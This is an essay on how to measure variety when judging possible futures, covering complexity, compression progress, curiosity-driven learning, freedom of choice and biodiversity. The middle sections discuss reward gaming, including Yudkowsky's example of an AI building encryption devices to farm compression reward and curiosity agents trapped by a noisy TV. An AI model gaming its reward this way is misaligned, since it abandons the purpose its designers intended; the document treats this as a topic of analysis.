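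Ammann and Puppe (2025), in *Preference diversity*, find the same pattern in a measure for committees. It counts the options that survive, where an option survives unless every member prefers the same alternative to it. If one member ranks three options a, b, c, only a survives, and adding a member who ranks them a, c, b changes nothing. But if the committee already has a second member who ranks them b, c, a, then a and b survive, and adding the member who ranks them a, c, b makes c survive too. Ammann and Puppe calculate the weights, find that some are negative, and conclude that the count is not a measure of diversity.

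That is a fair conclusion about committees. For someone judging futures, it means that attribute weights cannot capture everything she values in a combination. She can respond in several ways.

If she allowed negative weights, the formula would fit any scores and so rule nothing out. A weight would also no longer be the value of having a feature.

Alternatively, she could change the objects. If the unit is an encounter between a person and a painting, then "appreciated art" is an ordinary attribute of that encounter and can have a positive weight. The audience alone scores 1 for being people, and the encounter scores 1 for including people and another 1 for the appreciation. This works, but she must then decide which relationships create new units. A teacher with a pupil might qualify, and presumably a crystal lying beside another crystal should not.

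The last possibility is to treat the art as a cause. Nehring and Puppe treat keystone species, on which a whole ecosystem depends, in this way. They account for a keystone species' importance through its effect on other species' chances of survival and leave its own attribute weights unchanged. Similarly, a painting could have no weight of its own but make possible a new kind of experience that does have weight. This is the neatest repair for anyone who thinks that only experiences and lives have value in themselves, but it will not satisfy someone who thinks that the painting itself becomes valuable once a person appreciates it.

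The same difficulty affects the view that variety matters only among good things. On that view, differences between crystals may have no value in Noise but some value in a world where people collect and study them. A fixed weight for lattices can't reflect this, so someone who holds the view must either include the collectors in the unit or count only the difference the crystals make to the collectors' lives.

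### Is there one generic variety?

Someone could insist on weighting every grouping equally. Generic variety would then be the number of distinguishable things, but she would still have to say what distinguishes them. If location is enough, everyone in Copies is distinguishable from everyone else, and Copies has as much variety as Many Lives. If only internal differences count, Copies has almost no variety, and a speck of dust can count for as much as a person. Few people who praise variety have either measure in mind.

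Any richer measure needs unequal weights, and there are many ways to choose them. Baumgärtner argues in *Why the measurement of species diversity requires prior value judgements* that even measuring the diversity of species requires value judgements first. *From metrics to meaning* argues similarly that the common ecological indices contain value judgements about how much abundance should count, and that people will therefore keep disagreeing about diversity. Some sceptics conclude that the general concept of biodiversity is useless because there are so many rival measures of it. Bocchi replies in *Biodiversity Skepticism and Measurement Practices* that this inference relies on too simple a picture of how scientists measure things.

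Measuring generic variety requires choosing weights, but those weights needn't reflect moral value. A crystallographer can give weights to lattices and measure the variety of a mineral collection without believing that minerals matter morally. A chemist or a linguist could produce an equally generic measure that ranks the same worlds differently. "Generic variety" therefore refers to a large family of quantities, and someone who uses the term without stating the weights hasn't specified which one they mean.

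Leaving the weights unstated does less harm in a museum catalogue than in the claim that a future is good because it is varied. That claim has no definite content until the weights are fixed, and once they are, someone can ask why those differences should make a future good. MacAskill at least says where his weights come from when he writes of "variety worth having". We can ask someone who says less to score a few small collections for variety. If she gives two crystals with different lattices a higher score than either one alone, she has given lattices some weight, and she can then say whether she meant to.

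## Complexity and novelty as measures

Someone who would rather not assign weights to features could instead measure the complexity of a whole future, or how much novelty it keeps producing. Computer scientists have measures of complexity that require no list of attributes or table of similarities. If she values either quantity, she should want as much of it as possible, so we can test each measure by finding the future that would score highest.

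### The shortest program

The Kolmogorov complexity of a pattern is the length of the shortest program that produces it. We write the pattern as a string of zeros and ones, choose a programming language and count the program's length in bits. A million ones in a row have very low complexity, because a short program can print "1" a million times. The digits of π also have low complexity. The computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber notes in *Driven by Compression Progress* (2008) that they look random, and that simple statistical methods cannot predict the next digit better than chance, but that a short algorithm computes them all.

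No string needs a program much longer than itself, since a program can contain the string and print it. Most strings need a program about as long as themselves. There are 2^n strings of n bits but fewer than 2^(n−10) programs shorter than n − 10 bits, so fewer than one string in a thousand has a program more than 10 bits shorter than itself. A million coin flips will therefore almost certainly have close to the highest complexity possible for a million bits.

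Noise therefore scores highest. Many Lives scores lower, because bodies and languages contain repetition that a program can use to shorten the description. Copies scores far lower. If one life takes L bits to describe, a trillion identical lives take only about 40 bits more, to specify the number of copies.

Kolmogorov complexity also has the strange implication that, if the laws of nature are deterministic, the whole history of life could add only a couple of hundred bits to the complexity of the starting state and the laws. A short program can compute any later state of the universe from the laws, the starting state and the date, and specifying one moment among 10^60 takes about 200 bits. If the laws involve chance, complexity can grow much more, but nearly all of the growth comes from the random outcomes. *From Entropy to Epiplexity* (2026) lists the apparent inability of deterministic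 processes to create information as one of three seeming paradoxes of information theory. It traces these paradoxes partly to the assumption that observers have unlimited computing power.

### Depth and regularity

The physicist Charles Bennett proposed a different measure, logical depth. According to *A Unified Paradigm of Organized Complexity and Semantic Information Theory* (2016), he considered an object complex if the most likely explanation of its origin involves a long chain of causes. A pattern's logical depth is the time it takes to produce the pattern using the fastest program that is close to the shortest possible length. A sequence of coin flips is shallow because its shortest program just prints it. The state of a simple simulated world after a billion billion steps is deep if there is no shortcut to computing it. A program that contained the final state would print it quickly,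 but it would be far too long to qualify.

The physicists Murray Gell-Mann and Seth Lloyd proposed measuring only the information in a pattern's regularities, which they called effective complexity. We can describe a pattern in two parts. The first specifies a set of patterns with the same regularities, and the second picks out one member of that set. Effective complexity is roughly the length of the first part. For a million coin flips, the first part is only "any string of a million bits", and the second is a million bits long. *Effective Complexity and its Relation to Logical Depth* (Ay, Müller and Szkoła, 2008) defines the measure precisely and proves that incompressible strings have very little of it.

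| Pattern of a million bits | Kolmogorov complexity | Logical depth | Effective complexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| All ones | Very low | Low | Very low |
| Coin flips | About a million bits | Low | Very low |
| Final state of a long simulation with simple rules and no shortcut | Low | High | Low |

Both measures solve the problem of Noise. They may also be closer to what people have in mind when they admire ordered variety, with many differences under a few rules.

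The futures that score highest are still odd. Someone who wanted the deepest possible future would turn all the available matter into a computer, run one enormous calculation with no shortcut, and keep the output. The subject of the calculation would make no difference to the score. A future with very high effective complexity would be similar. Ay and colleagues prove that some strings have an effective complexity close to their own length, and that any string whose effective complexity exceeds a certain threshold must have astronomically large depth.

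Unfelt Invention scores high on logical depth because its machines build each discovery on earlier ones, so its later states are the product of a very long process. Its effective complexity is harder to judge. If everything in it follows from simple laws and a simple starting state, a short program generates it and its effective complexity is low, as in the last row of the table. The same is true of Many Lives. But an observer who described what she found, instead of deriving it from those laws, would have to list an enormous number of designs and technical standards. Neither measure gives a reason to rank Many Lives above Unfelt Invention, and if the machines run longer calculations than people do, logical depth ranks Unfelt Invention higher.

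Anything so intricate may have to be conscious, but someone who values it for that reason values consciousness and is using complexity as evidence of it.

Logical depth is also a poor guide to monoculture. Repeating an output takes little computing time, so Copies is about as deep as one of its lives. A civilisation could keep one very deep calculation in an archive, live the same life everywhere else, and still score very high on depth.

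### Rewarding an observer's progress

Whether something is new depends on what an observer already knows. Schmidhuber builds this into his account of curiosity, which applies to any agent, human or artificial, that keeps improving its own predictions. The agent follows four steps:

1. It stores the whole history of its actions and observations.
2. It keeps looking for shorter ways to encode that history.
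3. Whenever it finds one, it receives a reward in proportion to the number of bits saved.
4. It chooses the actions that it expects to bring the most reward.

The reward for an improvement, which Schmidhuber calls compression progress, is therefore

reward = length of the history in the old encoding − length of the same history in the new encoding

Suppose an agent's records of falling apples take up 10,000 bits. It then discovers a law of gravity, which takes 500 bits to state and leaves 2,000 bits of small errors to record. The records now take up 2,500 bits, so the reward is the 7,500 bits saved. More falling apples will bring no reward unless they help the agent find a better law, as Einstein's theory improved on Newton's.

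In Schmidhuber's scheme, an agent soon has nothing to gain from a dark room, because it can already encode what it sees in a few bits, or from a screen of white noise, because no encoding will make the noise shorter. Schmidhuber thinks that people choose music in much the same way. They avoid both a song they have just heard ten times and one whose rhythm and tonality are completely unfamiliar, and look for something in between that they can learn to follow. In this respect the scheme resembles human boredom, which other minds might lack.

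Compression progress is a more plausible measure of a good future than complexity. Noise scores nothing, and an outside observer of Copies would soon have nothing left to learn. But the result depends on whose progress we count. Everyone in Copies makes the same discoveries, but those discoveries are new to each person, so Copies may do as well as Many Lives if we add up everyone's progress.

The definition of the reward also leaves out experience. Schmidhuber argues that an agent will find it useful to have an internal code for itself, because the agent is involved in everything it does, and that we could call the agent conscious whenever this code is active. If he is right, the machines in Unfelt Invention might be conscious, and the test world might be impossible. Anyone who thinks his account sets too low a bar for consciousness has to accept that discoveries nobody experiences earn as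 much reward as any others.

In his paper, Schmidhuber presents compression progress as a drive, not a theory of what is good, and says that the real goal of many systems is to solve problems set from outside. In October 2009 he gave a talk on the idea at the Singularity Summit, a conference on the future of AI. The New Atlantis (2009), which covered the talk live, objected that people who love a Jackson Pollock painting do not love the simple equations that might lie behind it. Yudkowsky also attended, and by his later account Schmidhuber was recommending compression progress as the only goal an AI needed.

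### The encryption counterexample

Yudkowsky replied in the question session that something other than science would earn the most reward. An AI could build a device that chose a random secret key, used it to encrypt a long row of ones, and displayed the result. The AI would be unable to compress what it saw until the device revealed the key.

Suppose the row contains a million ones and the key has 256 bits. Before the AI has the key, its record of the display takes about a million bits. Afterwards it needs only the key, a note that the message was a million ones, and a program for the cipher, which it has to store only once. It saves almost a million bits, over a hundred times the reward for the law of gravity in the example above. The device can then choose another key and start again. The future with the highest score would be full of such devices, though anyone watching them would learn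 only random keys and the fact that the messages were rows of ones.

Looks (2010), in *Compression Progress, Pseudorandomness, & Hyperbolic Discounting*, discusses a similar example and credits it to Steve Rayhawk. A pseudorandom number generator is a program that turns a short random seed into a long sequence that looks random. An agent that sees only the sequence has to store it in full. Once the agent finds the seed, it can store the seed and the generator instead.

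A possible solution is to change how the agent measures the length of an encoding. Looks points out that if the measure ignores computing time, the agent does not need the seed. It can store the start of the sequence together with a program that tries every possible seed until one fits. This takes about as many bits as the seed itself, so revealing the seed brings no reward. If the measure instead adds the logarithm of the computing time, revealing an n-bit seed saves only about log(n) bits, which is a reward of about 8 for a 256-bit seed.

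But both answers require an agent that could try all 2^256 seeds, and no real agent could. Looks notes that compression progress is meant for agents with limited computing power. The trick works on these agents because their limits keep them from finding the seed until someone gives it to them.

The agent could instead ignore data from devices it had built itself. That would exclude Yudkowsky's device, but also a composer's music and a mathematician's proofs, which Schmidhuber regards as clear examples of compression progress.

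Looks's solution is to weight the data, so that compressing a pseudorandom sequence would be worth nothing, while compressing the contents of books or images of faces would be worth something. He admits that this is less elegant but thinks it describes people better, because even music and mathematics grow out of human bodily experience and are worth compressing only for that reason. The weighted measure relies on a judgement about what is worth understanding, much as attribute weights rely on a judgement about which differences matter.

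He also doubts that people try to maximize compression progress. People tend to discount the future hyperbolically, so the pull of a reward rises steeply as it becomes immediate. When they set their own pace, they take the quick rewards first and spoil the rest. Looks suggests that the most satisfying art prevents this by controlling the pace, even if the audience learns less in total. A detective novel that named the murderer on the first page would let readers understand the plot much sooner, but few readers would want that.

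The more recent *From Entropy to Epiplexity* defines epiplexity as the structure that an observer with limited computing power can learn from data. This excludes anything such an observer cannot predict, including the output of pseudorandom generators. Yudkowsky's device would presumably score low, because even with the key there is little structure to learn. But another device could invent the grammar of a language that nobody speaks, wait for the agent to learn it, and then invent another. Each grammar would have real structure, and the series could continue as long as there were new grammars simple enough to learn. The paper proposes epiplexity as a way to choose training data for AI systems, and arbitrary grammars may work well for that. Someone who wants to rank futures still has to decide whether an endless supply of them would make a future good.

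### The noisy TV

Programs built to seek novelty show what the simpler measures reward in practice. In 1990, Schmidhuber rewarded his first curious programs for prediction error, assuming that a program with large errors had much to learn. By 1991 he had switched to rewarding improvement in prediction, because a program rewarded for its errors will seek out noise.

Burda, Edwards and colleagues (2018), in *Large-Scale Study of Curiosity-Driven Learning*, tested the older kind of reward on 48 Atari games. Their programs played without seeing the score and received a reward only when they failed to predict what came next. With the more successful of two ways to encode the screen, they scored higher than random play in 75% of the games. The programs learned to avoid dying, because death sent them back to the start of the game, which they could already predict. Burda and colleagues suggest that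 curiosity worked because game designers lead players through a series of new challenges. If so, people had already selected the novelty in these games.

Burda and colleagues then built a maze of nine rooms with a reward in the room furthest from the start. Programs that received only that reward never found it. Programs that also received a reward for prediction error usually learned to reach it every time. The researchers then put a TV in the maze and gave the programs an action that changed it to a random channel, so a program could keep earning the prediction-error reward without exploring any further. Learning slowed drastically, although some programs eventually reached the goal consistently.

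Rewarding unfamiliar images instead of errors does not fully solve the problem. *BAMDP Shaping* (2024) describes a reward that would not trap a program in front of a TV flipping between a few preset images, but could keep it forever in front of a TV showing an infinite series of new ones. A TV showing noise is of the second kind because its patterns never repeat.

*Curiosity-Critic* (Bhaskara and Wang, 2026) compares several rewards in a grid of 900 squares. In one half, each square always shows the same picture of 200 black or white pixels. In the other half, every visit produces a new random picture. The program moves around the grid for 35,000 steps while it learns to predict the pictures. The figures are its average final errors on the learnable half over five runs.

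| What the program received a reward for | Final error |
|---|---|
| Prediction error | 7.11 |
| Visiting squares it had rarely visited | 5.59 |
| Drop in error after one learning step | 2.94 |
| Nothing (random moves) | 2.35 |
| Error above an estimate of the unavoidable error | 1.86 |
| Error above the true unavoidable error | 1.74 |

A program that predicted mid-grey for every pixel would have an error of 7.07, so the program rewarded for prediction error learned essentially nothing about the predictable half. It spent nearly all its time among the random pictures. The third reward, a simple version of Schmidhuber's 1991 idea, did worse than random moves. Bhaskara and Wang explain that a single learning step gives a very noisy estimate of how much a program can still learn. Their method trains a second network to estimate the error that will remain however long the program trains, and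 rewards only error above that estimate. It did best among the methods that did not use the true figure. The grid is tiny and has no obstacles, which helps random moves, so the ranking might change in a richer environment.

Even with a perfect measure of progress, an agent learns how much progress it has made only after doing the work. Herrmann and Schmidhuber (2026), in *Interestingness as an Inductive Heuristic for Future Compression Progress*, ask whether past progress can predict future progress. They ran every program up to a certain length in three simple computing systems, including about 2.3 billion programs in one, and recorded how the shortest known description of each output shrank as they allowed more running time. On average, the longer it had been since the last improvement, the less improvement remained.

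This prediction may help a curious machine decide where to look, but it does not help anyone decide whether what the machine finds is worth having. It uses only the timing of past improvements and ignores what the data are about. Herrmann and Schmidhuber acknowledge this concern and reply that an agent can take content into account through its prior, meaning its assumptions about which patterns are likely. But a prior describes what an agent expects to find, and the encryption device keeps yielding improvements even if the agent knows exactly how it works.

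### OMNI and human interestingness

In 2023 Zhang and colleagues introduced OMNI, a system that brings human judgement into the choice of what a program should learn next. A program rewarded only for learning can spend a long time on trivial variations, such as collecting three stones after it has learned to collect two. OMNI therefore uses a large language model as a model of what people find interesting, on the idea that it has absorbed human notions of what is new and worthwhile from the human writing in its training data. Herrmann and Schmidhuber accept that this works in practice.

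They doubt that OMNI will keep working as machines move into areas people have not explored. OMNI in effect selects what a human would want to learn next, but a machine with different knowledge and a different way of learning may make more progress on something else. A language model also has no privileged information about what it could itself still learn.

These objections are serious if the aim is to build a machine that learns as much as possible. For someone who wants variety worth having, OMNI's human filter is an advantage because it excludes novelty that nobody would care about. But the filter reflects what people have found interesting so far, while humanly valued diversity depends on what they would value on reflection. A model trained on human writing might rate most of Strange Lives as uninteresting, although people who came to understand that world might value it as highly as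 their own.

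## Variety that benefits people: options, experiences and species

Many people who praise variety mean that it is good for someone. More options help people find what suits them, new experiences keep life from becoming dull, and a forest with many species may contain a source of new medicine. In these claims, variety is either instrumentally valuable or part of welfare, so we can test a measure of variety by asking whether people are better off when it is higher.

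### Why three axioms force a count

In standard economic theory, a menu of options is only as good as the option a person picks from it. The economist Amartya Sen points out in his lecture *Freedom of Choice* (1987) that, under this theory, a person who lost every other option would be as well off as before. Foster (2010), in *Freedom, Opportunity and Wellbeing*, gives the example of Jill, a new graduate whose favourite job is civil engineering. Under the theory, she is equally well off whether she picks engineering from a wide range of good jobs or has no other job open to her.

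Pattanaik and Xu (1990), in *On Ranking Opportunity Sets in Terms of Freedom of Choice*, looked for a ranking of menus by the freedom they offer. They proposed three axioms:

- All menus with a single option offer the same freedom, because none of them offers a choice.
- A menu of two options offers more freedom than either option alone.
- Adding the same new option to two menus does not change how they rank against each other, and neither does removing it again.

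Each axiom looks harmless, but if the ranking is also transitive, together they allow only one rule, which is to count the options. The argument takes a few steps:

1. A menu with only teaching ties with a menu with only nursing, by the first axiom.
2. Add law to both. By the third axiom, teaching and law together tie with nursing and law together. We can keep adding jobs to both sides, so swapping teaching for nursing makes no difference in a menu of any size.
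3. The same goes for any other swap. A series of swaps turns any menu into any other menu of the same size, so all menus of the same size tie.
4. Teaching and law together beat teaching alone, by the second axiom. Adding more jobs to both sides shows that one extra option always increases freedom.
5. A menu with more options therefore always beats a menu with fewer.

Barberà, Bossert and Pattanaik (2004) report in their survey *Ranking Sets of Objects* that many people, including Pattanaik and Xu themselves, have found this rule too naive.

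Foster weakens the axioms to find out which one leads to counting options. He lets an extra option leave freedom unchanged, and he drops the part of the third axiom about removing options. The only rules that remain count options up to some ceiling. A rule with a ceiling of five, for example, treats a menu of six jobs and a menu of sixty as equal. Foster concludes that the first axiom is mainly responsible. If no single option is better than any other, only the number of options is left to compare. Watanabe's equal weights produced a bare count of objects for much the same reason.

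### Walking, hopping and blue trains

Sen rejected the first axiom. Suppose he wants to walk home from the office. In one case he may only walk, and in the other he may only hop on one leg. Sen thought it absurd to say that he is equally free in both cases. His example also counts against the second axiom, because being allowed to hop adds little to the freedom of someone who can already walk.

One could object that Sen makes freedom depend too much on one person's tastes. Jones and Sugden (1982) instead consider the preferences that reasonable people might have in the chooser's position. They call an option significant if at least one such person would strictly prefer it to everything else on the menu. Adding a significant option increases freedom, and adding any other option leaves it unchanged.

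These two rules conflict with the first axiom. Suppose every reasonable person would rather walk than hop. Under the two rules, a menu with both options offers more freedom than hopping alone and the same freedom as walking alone. Walking alone must then offer more freedom than hopping alone, but the first axiom implies that they offer the same amount. Someone who accepts both rules has to give up the idea that all single options offer the same freedom.

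She may also doubt that adding a significant option always helps. Barberà and colleagues describe an argument by Sugden that starts from John Stuart Mill's view that choosing develops a person's faculties. A person choosing among three jobs, none obviously best, has to think hard. Adding a fourth job that is clearly better removes the need to think. The person is better off but gets less exercise in choosing, so how we should measure a menu depends on why we value choice.

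Another complaint about counting options is that it treats near-duplicates as distinct. Painting some of a city's trains blue would raise the count, but it hardly gives travellers a new way to get to work. As Bossert and colleagues explain, Pattanaik and Xu proposed a measure in 2000 that deals with this. Someone first decides which pairs of options are similar, then sorts the menu into as few groups as possible so that all the options within a group are similar to one another. The score is the number of groups.

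Suppose voters can choose among four nearly identical right-wing parties and one centrist party. This menu scores 2, and a new left-wing party raises the score to 3. If the four nearly identical parties were left-wing instead, the new party would not raise the score.

Nehring and Puppe point out that this measure does not account for degrees of similarity. Two options are either similar or not, so a menu of a bicycle and a train may score the same as a menu of a bicycle and a rocket. The 2000 measure avoids counting duplicates, but it still counts worthless options. It keeps the first axiom because every single option forms one group, so hopping alone still ties with walking alone. If walking, hopping and crawling are dissimilar, a menu of all three scores 3.

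### Carter's case for options of any kind

In *A Measure of Freedom* (1999), the philosopher Ian Carter defends a quantitative measure of freedom. He accepts that freedom has specific value, meaning the value of being free to do particular worthwhile things. But he argues that it also has non-specific value, which does not reduce to the value of any particular option. Similarly, a person can sensibly want more money without knowing what she will buy.

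One reason to believe in non-specific value is that people do not know what they will want in ten years, or which odd activity will lead to a discovery. If they kept only the options that look worthwhile now, they would lose some that would have proved valuable later. Even hopping could be useful to someone who sprains an ankle on the way home.

Carter's distinction also suggests an answer to Sen. Being allowed only to walk may be much better than being allowed only to hop, without giving a person more freedom. Sen's lecture distinguishes how much freedom a person has from how important it is for their well-being. *Value Neutrality and the Ranking of Opportunity Sets* defends the related position that a ranking neutral between people's values must include a pure count. It replies to Robert Sugden's objection that even a purely quantitative measure presupposes some evaluative point of view.

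Option value can make the argument from ignorance precise. It is the value of keeping an option available before one knows whether one will want it. Suppose Jill is equally likely to end up preferring teaching or engineering. The job she prefers will be worth 10 to her and the other one 4. If only one job is open, her expected value is 7. If both are open, she will get 10, so the second job has an option value of 3, even though she will do only one of them. A third job worth 2 to her in either case would add nothing.

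The number of jobs on a menu would matter again if Jill knew less about which one would suit her. Suppose exactly one of ten jobs will suit her, and each is equally likely to be the one. A menu of three then has a 30% chance of including it, and each further job adds 10 percentage points. Foster notes that the economist Kenneth Arrow's way of valuing menus, which averages over the preferences a person might turn out to have, can reduce to Pattanaik and Xu's count when all possible preferences are equally likely.

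People are rarely so ignorant. Jill may not know whether she would enjoy teaching, but she can be fairly sure that if she hated teaching French she would also hate teaching Spanish. Adding the second language would therefore add almost nothing to her range of options. She can also be sure that some jobs would suit nobody. Foster thinks that people who want to treat all single options alike have to explain why we should ignore information about preferences when we have it. Westeren (2025), in *Preserving value in the face of climate change*, takes a similar view of future generations. We cannot predict what they will believe makes a life good, but he argues that we can still work out what kinds of options they will need to run their own lives.

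A defender of counting could argue instead that having options is good in itself, whatever people know. In *A Paradox for the Intrinsic Value of Freedom of Choice*, Gustafsson (2020) describes that claim as controversial and the claim that more choice tends to bring better outcomes as fairly uncontroversial. The intrinsic claim also still has the problem of where to draw the lines between kinds, since hopping on the left leg and hopping on the right leg could be one option or two.

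Even if Carter is right, his argument is about options open to somebody. Noise contains an enormous number of arrangements of matter, but nobody in it can choose among them.

### Varied experiences and emotions

Variety within a life is harder to assess than variety among options, because a person has to live through all of it. The psychologist Shigehiro Oishi and his colleagues call a life "psychologically rich" if it is full of varied, interesting experiences that change how the person sees the world. In *Happiness, Meaning, and Psychological Richness* (2020), they had about 3,700 people in nine countries choose between three kinds of life.

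| Life offered | Share choosing it, from the lowest country to the highest |
|---|---|
| Happy | About 50% to 70% |
| Meaningful | About 14% to 39% |
| Psychologically rich | About 7% to 17% |

They also asked 1,611 Americans and 680 Koreans what they most regretted, and whether undoing it would have made their lives happier, more meaningful or psychologically richer. About 28% of the Americans and 35% of the Koreans said psychologically richer.

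When allowed only one answer, a minority in every country therefore chose a rich life over a happy or meaningful life. Those who chose happiness may have wanted richness too. These preferences are direct evidence about what is good for people on a desire theory of welfare, but not on a hedonist theory, because people can be wrong about which life would feel best.

The answers also don't support generic variety. Oishi and his colleagues offered people interesting experiences that would change their outlook, not just a large number of different ones. Someone who sorted a new kind of gravel every day would have many different experiences, but probably not a rich life. Whether people would give up some quality for variety rather than repeat the best moment is a separate question, which belongs with the Saturation View.

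Research on emotional variety uses a much more generic measure. *Emodiversity and the Emotional Ecosystem* (Quoidbach, Gruber and colleagues, 2014) applies Shannon entropy, borrowed from ecology, to how often people feel different emotions. Someone who feels only joy scores 0, and someone who feels four unpleasant emotions equally often scores as high as someone who feels four pleasant ones equally often.

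In two studies with more than 37,000 respondents, people with higher scores tended to have better mental and physical health, including less depression and fewer visits to the doctor. The relationship remained after the researchers allowed for age, gender, personality and average levels of positive and negative emotion.

Brown and Coyne (2017), in *Emodiversity*, reanalysed both studies and argued that the findings were probably statistical artefacts. The entropy score and the average level of emotion come from the same answers, so they can rise and fall together. A person who reports almost no negative emotions, for example, will usually score low on both. A regression then has to estimate their separate effects from the few people in whom they differ, and one measure can appear to protect health only because the other is in the equation. Statisticians call this suppression, and Brown and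 Coyne attributed the results of one study to it. They argued that the original analysis in the other study had not properly checked how much emotional variety added once the equation included the simpler measures.

Quoidbach and colleagues replied in 2018 that their findings were robust and replicable. The dispute is about whether emotional variety predicts health at all. Even if it does, the two original studies can't show that variety improves health. Both were cross-sectional, so they compared different people at one time instead of following what happened when someone's emotions changed. Depression can dull many feelings at once, so poor health might be a cause of low emotional variety rather than a result of it. An active social life might also improve health and bring a wider range of emotions. To find out whether variety itself helps, researchers would have to increase it in some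 randomly chosen people, keep their average mood the same as everyone else's, and compare their later health.

### Do distinctive species serve people better?

In a version of Carter's argument, conservationists often say that we should keep as many different plants as we can because nobody knows which one will provide the next drug or crop. Whether species variety is also good in itself is a separate question. As a stand-in for unknown future uses, conservationists often propose phylogenetic diversity, the combined branch length of a family tree, as in Weitzman's three-species example. A lineage on a long branch has had more time to evolve features that its relatives lack, so a set of species with more total branch length should have more features that people might someday use.

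Forest, Grenyer and colleagues (2007), in *Preserving the Evolutionary Potential of Floras in Biodiversity Hotspots*, tested the idea on the plants of South Africa's Cape region. They built an evolutionary tree of 735 genera and compared the number of genera in each area with the amount of evolutionary history those genera represented. The two did not match well, so a planner who counted genera would protect different areas from one who measured evolutionary history. They then added records of which plants people use for medicine and other purposes. Plants with the same kind of use tended to be related, but different uses occurred in different parts of the tree. Protecting the most evolutionary history was therefore the best way to preserve a range of useful features without knowing which will matter.

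Molina-Venegas, Rodríguez and colleagues (2021) asked the same question worldwide in *Maximum Levels of Global Phylogenetic Diversity Efficiently Capture Plant Services for Humankind*. Using a global review of recorded plant uses, they compared sets of plants chosen for maximum phylogenetic diversity with sets chosen at random. The diverse sets covered significantly more uses.

Both studies had to rely on uses that people have already found. If past uses are a fair sample of future ones, the results support protecting evolutionary variety as a form of insurance. The results are weaker evidence if people have studied some branches of the evolutionary tree much more than others. A set of species with more kinds of use is also not necessarily worth more to people, since losing wheat would be worse than losing several minor dyes.

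The results for animals are less favourable. *Prioritizing Phylogenetic Diversity Captures Functional Diversity Unreliably* (Mazel, Pennell and colleagues, 2018) used data on more than 15,000 vertebrate species to measure functional diversity, the variety of traits that affect what a species does in its ecosystem. Sets of species chosen for maximum phylogenetic diversity had 18% more functional diversity than random sets on average, but in over a third of the comparisons they had less.

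Closely related species can evolve very different diets, and distantly related ones sometimes evolve the same way of life, as whales and sharks did when both came to hunt in the open sea. A planner who chose whales and sharks because they are far apart on the evolutionary tree might get less variety of function than she expected.

If a planner has no information about traits, an average gain of 18% is better than choosing at random, although she could do worse in her own region. If she has good data on traits, she can choose species by their traits directly. But traits are only a proxy for what ecosystems do, and Mazel and colleagues did not measure pollination, clean water or any other service.

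### When a generic measure is a good stand-in

Suppose a farmer can plant two varieties of potato, and each has a 50% chance of surviving a new disease. If their chances are independent, there is a 75% chance that at least one variety will survive. If both rely on the same resistance gene, they will survive or fail together, and the chance stays at 50%. Differences in skin colour or leaf shape are worth measuring only if they correlate with differences in resistance.

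For both jobs and wild plants, a generic measure of variety is a good stand-in for benefit if things that score as different also tend to be useful in different circumstances or to different people. It is most helpful when people cannot predict which things they will need, and when keeping things that turn out to be useless takes few resources. Seed banks come close to meeting these conditions, since nobody knows which diseases future crops will face and a packet of seeds takes up little room.

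A generic measure of variety misleads when people already know a lot about which items are good. The malaria parasite is on a long evolutionary branch of its own, but people know enough about it to decide whether to protect it in the wild without measuring diversity. The measure also misleads when an extra item burdens people who would rather not have it. An unwanted emotion does this because people have to live through it, whereas they can turn down a job they don't want.

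Sometimes people benefit from less variety. Bossert and colleagues mention a coalition that becomes stronger by admitting another member with very similar views. Many incompatible plugs for the same device would give travellers more variety without benefiting them.

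## Whether diversity is good in itself

Job seekers, farmers and patients who need new drugs all benefit from variety. Some people think variety would be good even if nobody benefited from it, a belief much older than the formulas for measuring diversity.

One early version is the principle of plenitude, which the historian Arthur Lovejoy named in *The Great Chain of Being* (1936). It holds that the universe contains every kind of thing that could exist. In Plato's *Timaeus*, the god who makes the world is good and free of envy, and he wants mortal creatures in it because it would be incomplete without them. Plenitude is a claim about what exists, but Plato's reasoning assumes that a fuller world is a better one.

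The medieval theologian Thomas Aquinas wrote that although an angel is better than a stone, it does not follow that "two angels are ...". Elsewhere he explained that no single creature could represent God's goodness adequately, so God made many kinds, each supplying something the others lack. On this account, the stone belongs in the world because it is good in a way that an angel is not, so the value of variety depends on what it consists of.

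Gottfried Wilhelm Leibniz, writing in the early eighteenth century, thought that the best world combines the greatest possible variety with the greatest possible order. In his *Theodicy* he asks whether it would be reasonable to fill a library with a thousand well-bound copies of Virgil, or to eat nothing but partridge. His standard counts against both Copies, which has little variety, and Noise, which has little order.

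Today the claim is most familiar from conservation. The biologist Michael Soulé wrote in 1985 that the diversity of life has intrinsic value whatever its uses, as *Value pluralism supports portfolio approaches in conservation* recounts. The same claim appears in the preamble to the Convention on Biological Diversity, which every member of the United Nations except the United States has ratified. *Animal cultures matter for conservation, but also to animals* reports an argument that extends the claim to behaviour that animals learn from one another. These claims all concern living things, which many people already value for other reasons. Baum and Owe ask more generally whether people who value diversity should value all of it, just as utilitarians value all pleasure and not only certain pleasures.

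### Three objects in a capsule

The philosopher G. E. Moore proposed judging a thing's intrinsic value by imagining it in complete isolation. Baum and Owe adapt his test with the capsule that outlasts the universe. In their first example, they would send a cup, a ball and a shoe rather than three cups, because they think each additional cup adds less value than the one before.

They then raise a problem with their own example. One of Napoleon's hats sold for $1.4 million because it had been his, not because of anything in the hat itself. The cup, the ball and the shoe would be the last relics of humanity, and their value might likewise come from that connection.

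To remove it, Baum and Owe turn to unknown objects, which have never existed before and can exist only in the capsule. They call them a blargh, a criftula and a dombit, and still want one of each. They want the same result even if a random process fills the capsule and no human choice is involved. They confidently conclude that diversity is intrinsically valuable in at least some cases.

The argument has four premises:

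- The objects cannot be useful to anyone.
- The two loads are equal in everything except diversity.
- The mixed load is better.
- What makes it better lies in the objects, not in the person judging them.

The first premise is true by stipulation, but people may find it hard to keep in mind. Someone packing for an unknown future normally takes a range of things, and that habit may affect her answer even when she knows nobody will open the capsule.

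The second is harder to accept, because nobody knows what the objects are worth. Suppose each kind has a 50% chance of being worth 10 and a 50% chance of being worth nothing, independently of the others. Three dombits have an expected value of 15, and so does a mixture of one object of each of the three kinds. But there is a 50% chance that the three dombits are worth nothing, and only a 12.5% chance that the whole mixture is. A person could prefer the mixture just to make it more likely that something good survives. Her preference would then be a form of insurance and would not show that she values diversity itself.

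Insurance can also be a reason to prefer sameness. If each kind has a 50% chance of being a creature in agony, the capsule has a 50% chance of containing no agony if it holds three of one kind, but only a 12.5% chance if it holds the mixture. Someone who cared most about avoiding agony would choose three of one kind. Few people think of this when they hear the word "dombit", presumably because they assume an unknown object is harmless at worst.

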